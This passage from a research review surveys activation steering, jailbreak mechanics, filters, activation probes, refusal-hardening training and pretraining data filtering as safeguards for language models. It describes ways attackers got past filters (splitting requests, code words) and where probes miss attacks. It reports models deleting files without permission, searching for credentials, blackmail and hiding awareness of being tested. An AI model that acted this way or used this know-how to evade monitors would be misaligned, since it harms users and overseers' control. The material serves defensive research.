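This is strong evidence that much of the damage is avoidable, at least for these vectors. But Li and Kasneci chose three traits that were especially easy to steer. The developer also has to collect harmful prompts and train a correction for the vector. Xiong and colleagues report early success with a simpler remedy, mixing harmful prompts into the data they use to compute the compliance vector.

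### Steering only when a condition is met

Another remedy is to steer only some prompts. In Conditional Activation Steering, a method from 2024, developers compute a second vector c for the kind of prompt that needs steering. The program adds the full steering vector if the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and c exceeds a threshold, and otherwise adds nothing.

Siu and colleagues tested this kind of condition in their benchmark. For refusal, it kept the full effect of unrestricted steering, with side effects nearly as small as those of a more cautious setting. It also worked well on average for hallucination, although one Llama model became more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests. For bias, it often failed to separate the prompts that needed steering from ordinary ones because they were too similar.

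Newer methods do more than turn steering on or off. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength using separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and AlphaSteer learns a change meant to leave harmless prompts unaffected. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) uses a probe to set the strength and reports less toxic text and a smaller loss of performance than earlier conditional methods. *GAPS* (2026) notes that most such methods still add the whole vector when they steer, and instead decides separately whether to steer each entry of the activation.

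Steering only when a condition is met limits how often side effects occur, but they can still occur at full strength whenever the program steers. The condition also has to match the right prompts. The Maryland results suggest this will be hardest with jailbreaks, because they make harmful requests resemble harmless ones inside the model.

### Testing after each change

Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch. Developers would compare the model with and without it before release, and again whenever they change the vector, the layers or the strength. The tests would include automated jailbreaks. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) adds that the configuration should stay fixed throughout testing, because developers can't adjust the strength of a deployed system to suit each test.

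Researchers found most of the damage described here through such tests, but it is less certain how much damage the tests would prevent in practice. Tests using only plain harmful requests would have missed most of the weakness that Goyal and Daumé found, and tests limited to fraud would show little about how the same vector affects requests for malware.

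## What prompt-level safeguards miss and what internal monitoring adds

A steered model that has become easier to jailbreak does less damage if another safeguard stops the harmful answer. Besides the system prompt and trained refusal, companies that offer language models can add filters, which are separate classifiers that check the model's input or output text, and probes, which check the model's activations while it computes an answer.

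### What each safeguard works on

| Safeguard | What it works on | Against a user of an interface | Against someone with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's input, to which it adds instructions | Helps, but a jailbreak can override it | No effect if they leave it out |
| Trained refusal | The weights | Stops most plain requests, but fewer jailbreaks | Cheap to remove from many open models |
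| Input filter | The text of the request | Catches plain requests, but can miss disguised ones | No effect if they don't run it |
| Output filter | The text of the answer | Catches plain answers, but can miss coded ones | No effect if they don't run it |
| Probe | The activations for the request and the answer | Catches some requests whose wording hides their purpose | No effect if they don't run it |

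Only trained refusal is part of the weights, and directional ablation can remove it with little compute, though developers are working on training that would make this harder. The other four safeguards are text or software that an operator adds when running the model. A company that hosts an open model can still run filters and probes on its own customers' conversations, but it can't make others who run the model do the same.

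People who use a model through an interface can't turn off any of these safeguards, and they may learn only whether the model answered. But they can reword a request and try again.

### The system prompt after refusal is suppressed

Trained refusal normally makes it hard to tell how much a system prompt contributes. Arditi and colleagues could measure this because they had models without a working refusal direction. These are the attack success rates of their six altered models on the 159 harmful requests mentioned earlier:

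| Altered model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The default prompt prevented most harmful answers in the Llama 2 models but had no useful effect in the Qwen models. The prompts' wording does not seem to fully explain the difference. Llama 2's prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's contains only a statement that the model is a helpful assistant. But when the researchers gave Llama 2's prompt to the altered Qwen models, the rate of harmful answers fell only to 75.5% for the 7B model and 78.0% for the 14B model.

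They then tried 12 system prompt settings on the two 7B models, including an empty prompt and no prompt at all. Llama 2 answered 30.0% of the requests on average, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points, while Qwen answered 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama 2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general, though the researchers don't know why.

Llama 2 may have learned to treat system prompts as especially important. Following them would then give it a second way to decline requests, which ablation leaves mostly intact. Results from Wang, Miehling and colleagues give this idea mixed support. After the models' directions for safety refusal were removed, the models still followed an instruction to refuse everything, but not one to decline harmful requests.

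Someone with the weights can omit the system prompt, so the last column of the table is the relevant one for them. For a hosted model, the prompt is still useful because a company can change it quickly. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests), safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the programming interface with no system prompt. With Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found weaknesses in conversations about suicide and self-harm and in some areas of child safety, and largely dealt with them by updating the claude.ai prompt.

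Prompt-level fixes don't apply when customers use the API and write their own system prompts. A customer can also write a system prompt that makes a model less safe. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts than Sonnet 4.6.

### Text filters and disguised requests

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes how attackers got past an earlier pair of filters, one for requests and one for answers. Some attackers split a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces, for instance by spreading it across a computer program, and asked the model to put the pieces together. Others had the model write its answer in code words, so the answer looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the question.

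Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack that used similar disguises and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy even less.

The team replaced the two filters with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the request. People paid to break the system found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the old filters and 2 in 226,000 against the new classifier. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. But the new classifier needed about 50% more computation, because it checked answers with a larger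 language model than the old answer filter had used.

### What jailbreaks change inside the model

A jailbreak can be a role-play, a poem or a string of gibberish, and a text filter may have to learn each form separately. The different forms may have more in common inside the model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared 26 types of jailbreak using 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they computed a "jailbreak vector", a difference-in-means vector from the same requests with and without the jailbreak.

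In four models that were fairly easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different types of jailbreak had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. The researchers then subtracted one of these vectors while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously worked. Averaged over many types of jailbreak, most vectors, including one from gibberish suffixes, reduced the success rate from 100% to below 5%. The least effective reduced it to 14%, while random vectors of the same length left it at 57–71%. Jailbreaks that look very different thus seem to rely partly on the same internal change.

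Part of that change is a weaker harmfulness signal. Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the request align less with this direction. To test whether this mattered, they removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the steering. The vectors then stopped far fewer jailbreaks. The share that still worked rose from 2% to 48% in Vicuna 13B and from almost none to 30% in Qwen 14B.

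In MPT 7B, the removal made almost no difference, so jailbreaks must work mainly in some other way. The size of the drop in harmfulness also didn't predict how often a type of jailbreak succeeded. Zhao, Huang and colleagues had found that with some jailbreaks the harmfulness signal stayed strong while the refusal signal fell. The results may differ partly because the two groups' harmfulness directions represent different things. Ball and colleagues checked theirs by showing that adding it causes refusal. Adding a refusal direction would do the same, so their direction may be a mixture of harmfulness and refusal.

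A monitoring probe that measures only harmfulness could miss a jailbreak that weakens the harmfulness signal. But many jailbreaks shift the model's activations in a similar way, and a probe could be trained on examples to detect that shift.

### What a probe can detect

Probes can detect other properties too, such as hallucinations. In the early version of their *Science* study, Beaglehole and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then trained a classifier to combine the results. This method detected hallucinations with 93.8% accuracy on the HaluEval benchmark, compared with 65.2% for prompting GPT-4o to judge the text and 60.0% for prompting Llama. Llama's activations therefore contained information that its prompted answers did not use.

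The comparison gives the probes an advantage, because they were trained on labeled examples from the same benchmark and GPT-4o was not. Their higher score may come partly from learning what that benchmark's false answers tend to look like. On another hallucination benchmark, FAVA, the best probes scored 68.4% and GPT-4o 66.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

The type of probe made little difference on HaluEval. The best result used Recursive Feature Machines, but linear regression in every layer reached 92.9%, and logistic regression on the single best layer reached 92.8%. Simple probes need very little compute, so this helps companies that want to monitor every token.

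### Probes in deployed systems

In 2026, several AI companies published results on probes for detecting misuse. Anthropic's probe is linear and uses activations from every layer of the model it protects. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

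The training data had one label for each whole conversation, but the probe has to score every token as it arrives. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening toward 50%, because half the conversations containing it are labeled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most of the weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful. The probe could then give the opening a low score and still give a high score when the harm appeared. They also averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token couldn't cause an alarm.

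In the final system, the probe checks all conversations and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores. This works better than combining two text classifiers, probably because the probe and the classifier make more independent mistakes. The researchers compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real requests flagged |
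|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is the clearest result. The last system also had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but that rate is based on a single case. At the rate of the system above it, testers would have found about 1.7 in the same number of attempts, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement. With automated tools and a lot of effort, experts outside the paid program found jailbreaks against the version with two classifiers that worked on all the target questions.

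The last system's flag rate comes from a month of running in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or one request in 2,000. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which is a good reason to have it escalate requests instead of refusing them.

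At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that now protect Gemini, Google's main model. These are the error rates for a simple linear probe, the probe the team selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judging the text:

| Test | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
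|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
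| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| New disguises written by an AI | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe performed about as well overall as the language model that judged the text, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks, so activations can reveal a purpose that the wording hides. But it missed twice as many of the new jailbreaks as the language model did. In these, Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised each attack as a natural-sounding story. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

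In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues described a probe for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. They divided long agent sessions into chunks, such as one request or one action, and trained the probe on more than a million labeled chunks. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation, so its score for a token can depend on what came before. It detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that judged the text. The researchers set both to flag at most about 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set.

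This comparison does not cleanly test activations against text, because Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that judged each chunk once, while the probe was trained specifically on cyber misuse. The probe's training labels came from a slower process that questions a language model several times. On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other text classifiers did better than the probe when few false alarms were acceptable.

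Alfano and colleagues also found that the probe slowed the model down on real hardware, even though it needs very little arithmetic. With 64 simultaneous users, the model's output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared one of the four graphics chips that ran the model. Giving the probe its own fifth chip reduced the loss to 0.6%, but the average output per chip then fell by about a fifth.

### Where probes fail

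The simple probe in Google's test missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose 10 consecutive harmful tokens score 5 each and 990 harmless ones score −1 each. The average is −0.94, so the prompt looks harmless. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average for every stretch of 10 tokens and uses the highest one, which in this example is 5.

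But a long text also has more stretches that could score highly by accident. Another probe in the test, which used the highest-scoring individual tokens, caught every long attack but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost. Other changes in the data may not have a fix yet. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

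Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million prompts are attacks. A probe that misses 8.58% of attacks and flags 0.7% of harmless prompts, as the selected probe does on short prompts, would catch about 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. A company that blocked every flagged prompt would block about 77 harmless prompts for each attack it stopped, so a second check is almost unavoidable. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this when they set their thresholds, giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack.

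False alarms are especially disruptive in long sessions, because one can interrupt hours of harmless work. The Reflection AI probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while Kimi K3, which judged each whole session at once, flagged 0.03%.

Probes also depend on the exact version of the model. Fine-tuning changes how a model represents things, and so does quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) argues that researchers had not systematically tested whether an existing probe stays reliable after such updates. Text filters avoid this problem because they don't use the model's activations. A company that relies on probes should at least retest them after every update.

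Internal monitoring is also limited because a property that predicts a behavior may not cause it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect hallucinations, but steering on what the probes had found did not correct them in any of the seven models tested. In models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output signaled hallucinations about as well as the probe, or better. The probe's main advantage was that it could raise an alarm before the model had written anything. A monitor can be useful without finding a cause, but a developer who wants to fix a problem by suppressing what a probe detects must first show that the suppression works.

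Attackers can also search for prompts that get past a probe. When Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam, the probe reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. An automated system had developed these attacks against Beam without the probe, so it had no chance to adapt to the probe. Even so, at least one attack succeeded for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behavior, down from 77.

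### Steering as a way to find rare failures

Steering can also help developers test their safeguards. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses partly suppressed refusal to estimate how often a model fails. The researchers began by measuring how much ordinary tests miss, giving five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it wrote 10,000 varied answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

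With so many answers, the judge has to be very accurate. If it mislabeled one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests that received only safe answers would appear to have received at least one harmful answer. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but errors could still account for some of the increase.

Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. The researchers got similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by using answers from a steered model and weighting them to correct for the steering. They kept the steered model close to the original by blending the two models' predictions and switching back to the original after the first part of each answer. They chose the steering strength by a formal search, because weak steering produces too few failures and strong steering produces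 failures that the original model would almost never have.

The estimated chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about one in 8 million of giving a harmful answer, but for one of 25 ordinary paraphrases, the chance was 28%. Testing a single version of a request can therefore be very misleading.

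Developers can use such estimates to predict the worst case among new requests. If F is the share of requests whose risk is at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that level is

1 − Fⁿ

For example, if one request in 1,000 exceeds the level, the chance that at least one of 500 new requests does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Predictions from 30% of the reworded requests matched the results for the other 70% well, but all the requests came from the same benchmark, and real users may ask quite different things. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also notes that the steering requires access to the weights, so outside testers can't apply the method to a closed model unless the company lets them.

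### Steering in system cards

Anthropic used steering in its safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview and described the results in the model's 2026 system card. In one experiment, researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before the destructive action and had an earlier version of the model continue it many times, with and without steering.

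Steering toward calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering toward frustration or paranoia, or toward personas such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, the same positive emotion vectors were on average more active before destructive actions, which suggests that the effect isn't just an artifact of steering. A "calm" vector had earlier stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from blackmailing anyone, so a vector that makes a model safer in one situation can make it less safe in another.

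Another experiment used a session in which the model had searched for passwords and other credentials that it was not supposed to have. When researchers amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to go on. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means instead. In some other situations, moderate amplification increased bad behavior and stronger amplification led to refusal. The researchers think that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is bad. A tester who tried only one strength could easily get the direction of the effect wrong.

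The team also used probes and a tool that describes activations in words to look for signs that the model recognized it was being tested, excluding conversations that openly mentioned testing. The model showed some awareness of being tested in 7.6% of its turns, mostly without saying so, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Because a model might behave better when it recognizes a test, the researchers also ran some of their alignment tests while steering against these signs of awareness. Anthropic's later system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 again reported that the model didn't always mention its awareness of being tested, and that its internals indicated awareness that some of its reckless actions were wrong while it took them.

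Anthropic also planned to use steering as a safeguard in Fable 5. According to a commentary on LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, the company announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests and steer the model, without telling users, to keep it from helping them develop frontier models. After a strong negative reaction, Anthropic changed this within 48 hours. When a request triggers the classifiers, an older model, Opus 4.8, now answers instead, and users can see that this has happened. With hidden steering, users couldn't have known whether a poor answer came from the safeguard or from the model's limits.

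### The case for testing behavior

Developers still learn a lot from observing what models do. OpenAI built new tests from failures it had seen in use, and found that improving a model on those tests also made it safer after release. One failure was that models forgot instructions during long tasks, and training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that checks the whole task for signs that the model is getting around a restriction, since a single action may look harmless out of context.

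Incidents during cybersecurity tests also changed Anthropic's overall judgment of risk. They made the company less certain, so in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". Developers can act on such observed behavior without first agreeing on what a feature means.

Internal methods also depend on behavioral tests. Researchers learned that the "risky code" feature could cause refusal only by observing the steered model's behavior. Probes need labeled examples of harmful conversations, and a company can measure their errors only by comparing their outputs with what users asked and how the model answered. People outside the company can run behavioral tests too.

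Behavioral tests cover only the situations someone thought to try, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Reading activations can sometimes detect that recognition, and steering can bring out failures that would otherwise take thousands of attempts to find. Both methods are most useful for deciding which behavior to test next and how far to trust a good test result.

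## Training models so that refusal is harder to remove

Anyone with a model's weights can undo ordinary refusal training with little compute by ablating the refusal direction. Since 2024, several teams have looked for training methods that make refusal harder to remove. Most of these methods are designed to stop attackers who write prompts or change activations. Defending against an attacker who can retrain the model is much harder.

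### Refusing without the refusal direction

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) first compared harmful requests with and without four kinds of jailbreak. In three models, all four jailbreaks shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Ablating the direction during training could therefore stand in for many different jailbreaks.

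Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. On a random share of those requests, the program removes the refusal direction from the activations, and the model still has to produce the refusal. It can do this only by relying on other signs of harm. The researchers recompute the direction every few steps, because it moves as the weights change, and they mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. After training, the model runs normally. These are the results before and after ReFAT:

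| Model | Attack success with refusal direction removed | Attack success with requests rewritten by another model | Risky-sounding harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% → 10.4% | 29.9% → 11.5% | 97.2% → 97.6% | 65.9 → 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% → 21.1% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 92.4% → 88.4% | 58.9 → 58.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% → 18.8% | 38.4% → 8.8% | 89.2% → 88.7% | 52.0 → 52.4 |

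After ordinary refusal training on the same data, ablation still succeeded 44–70% of the time, so the extra refusals alone don't explain the gain. Mistral scored just as low on harmless requests with ordinary training. ReFAT needs about 50% more forward passes through the model than ordinary fine-tuning, while an older method that searches for new adversarial suffixes during training needs more than 2,500 times as many.

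Some suffixes still bypassed refusal, often by switching the conversation to another language or to slang. This may be because Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from ordinary English requests. They tested the model against attackers who write prompts, optimize prompts using the model's weights, or ablate the refusal direction, but not against attackers who fine-tune the model.

### Circuit breakers

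People can ask for something harmful in many ways, but the model may use similar activations to produce the answers. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to disrupt the activations that produce harmful answers, whatever the prompt.

They trained small additions to a model's weights while keeping the original model for comparison. On harmful text, they minimized

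rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of the new and original activations)

Suppose the original activation is (3, 4). If the new activation is the same, the loss is 1. If training changes it to (4, −3), which is at right angles to the original, the loss is 0 and no longer changes the activation. On harmless conversations, a second loss penalizes any distance between the new and original activations. A model that starts a harmful answer should then be unable to continue it usefully, while its ordinary answers should stay much the same.

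Across ten test conditions, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B. In one condition, which suppressed refusal by changing the activations directly, the success rate in Llama fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. General ability dropped by less than 1%, so the claim of "almost no penalty on standard capability" is accurate. However, that claim doesn't cover refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama.

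Zou and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the same data and stopped any answer it flagged. At the same level of over-refusal in Llama, the probe cut the average attack success rate across five conditions from 32.6% to 9.0%, while circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. The attackers didn't know about the probe, so the probe's result may overstate how well it works.

### Tying refusal to the recognition of harm

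Harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *HARC*, by researchers at Tsinghua University, Southeast University and Microsoft, examined how three jailbreaks exploit this separation. Asking the model to play a persona weakened the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Rewriting the request did the opposite, and disguising it as code weakened both. In the first two jailbreaks, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its harmful answer, apparently too late to make it refuse.

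The researchers therefore trained the model at two points, the end of the prompt and the start of the answer. At each point they measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the two directions, p_harm and p_refusal. On harmful requests, they minimized

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

where m is a target value. If m were 0.5 and the similarities were 0.6 and 0.1, the loss would be 0 + 0.4, and training would raise only the refusal signal. On harmless requests, the loss penalizes any positive similarity. Nothing in the formula ties one signal to the other. The coupling comes from training both to be high on the same requests and low on the rest. Two more terms reward explicit refusals and keep the model's predictions on harmless requests close to the original ones.

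The researchers compared HARC with circuit breakers and with Conditional Activation Steering, which adds a refusal vector only to prompts that meet a condition:

| Model and method | Attack success, four jailbreaks | Attack success, code disguise only | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, CoCoNot | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-3.1-8B* | | | | | |
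| Original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 66.8 |
| HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 67.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 27.7% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 66.6 |
| Conditional steering | 35.5% | 34.3% | 28.3% | 26.2% | 55.9 |
| *Qwen-2.5-7B* | | | | | |
| Original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 71.4 |
| HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 71.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 50.9% | 39.2% | 5.7% | 8.1% | 70.1 |
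| Conditional steering | 58.9% | 40.2% | 12.6% | 13.4% | 69.8 |

HARC made both models much more resistant to jailbreaks and, on most measures, less prone to over-refusal. Another method in the comparison, RepBend, reached an attack success rate of 1.9% on Qwen, but the model then refused every harmless request in both over-refusal tests.

The code disguise remained a problem because HARC strengthens a harmfulness signal that the model already has, and that signal was weak on these prompts. HARC helped more in Llama-3.1-70B, where the success rate of the code disguise fell from 68.8% to 24.2%.

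HARC is meant to stop attackers who can only write prompts, but the researchers didn't test prompts designed specifically to defeat it. They found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid it. They suggest this is a drawback of HARC's narrow focus, since a change that leaves most of the model alone is easier to reverse.

### Steering toward refusal at run time

An operator who doesn't want to retrain a model can add a refusal vector while it runs. Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Always Refuse*, computed a difference-in-means vector from about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts, and added it to Llama 3.1 8B during the first few tokens of each answer. They tested it on 2,210 jailbreak-style prompts, of which 210 were harmless:

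| Setting | All prompts refused | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.3% | 51.9% | 5.2% |
| Safety instruction in the system prompt | 45.7% | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Steering toward refusal | 62.8% | 31.3% | 7.1% |

Steering worked better than the written instruction, but nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded. Over-refusal rose by only about four prompts out of 210, too few to measure the increase precisely. Steering did best when the harmful purpose was explicit and often failed on technical requests with a plausible innocent use. The printed formula subtracts the unsafe average from the safe one, which is the reverse of the usual refusal direction, and there is no explanation in the abstract of why adding the result makes the model refuse more.

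Like a probe, this defense protects only hosted models.

### How the defenses did in later tests

Circuit breakers have had the most scrutiny. Within weeks of their publication, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) argued that the original tests may have overestimated their robustness to attacks on a model's internal representation of the prompt. The HARC comparison found circuit breakers effective in Llama but weak in Qwen, although it comes from a paper promoting a competing method.

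In *TamperBench*, the broadest test so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models, including versions of Llama 3 8B with ReFAT, circuit breakers and three other defenses. They tried many settings for each attack and counted only those that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a knowledge test. A judge rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it.

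The defenses made little difference. A later variant of circuit breakers averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model trained with it scored about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45% for the original. Some defenses helped against a much weaker form of fine-tuning. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one of them for that attack, it cut the harmfulness score in Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07.

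Eight of the nine attacks were forms of fine-tuning, and none was directional ablation, so the results don't contradict ReFAT's success against ablation. But that success offers less protection than it seems to, because anyone who can ablate a direction in a downloaded model can also fine-tune the model.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Even if no known training method makes refusal permanent, developers can limit what a model would reveal without it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. A keyword list flagged 8–9% of the documents. The stricter filter removed all of these, while a milder one kept the documents that a classifier cleared, about half of those flagged in the final phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of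 the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did no better than guessing on questions about the removed subjects in the harder of two formats, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. The models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defenses could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly made circuit breakers ineffective, but it didn't bring back the knowledge that filtering had removed.

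Filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up when the model was also fine-tuned. Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behavior. Other teams that had removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can pick up toxicity or compliance from almost anywhere in its training data.

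### What filtering costs in useful knowledge

Harmful and useful knowledge often occur in the same text. To keep more of the useful knowledge, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighboring subject to keep. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the resulting model was about as good as an unfiltered one trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. Biology scores fell slightly, while other subjects were unaffected.

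Removing medical tokens from the training data made it easier to teach models to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, these models refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering did much worse and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). This cut the model's margin above guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% and preserved its useful abilities. A good deal of the harmful knowledge therefore remained. For example, if guessing gave 25%, a model that had scored 55% would still score about 45%.

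The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, errors and damage to data quality as obstacles to filtering training data at full scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experiments are also slow. A developer who filters too much may find out only after an expensive training run.

Newer methods put sensitive knowledge in a separate part of the model instead of discarding it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserved some parameters for biology in a model trained on Wikipedia, then removed them. For the same loss of biology knowledge, this preserved more knowledge of other subjects than either of two data filters did. The stricter filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses several removable modules, so a company could give trusted biologists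 a version that the public doesn't get. According to Anthropic, this method matched data filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. *DETER* (2026) tries to go beyond filtering by using the excluded text during pretraining to make the subject harder to learn later.

### How long filtering lasts

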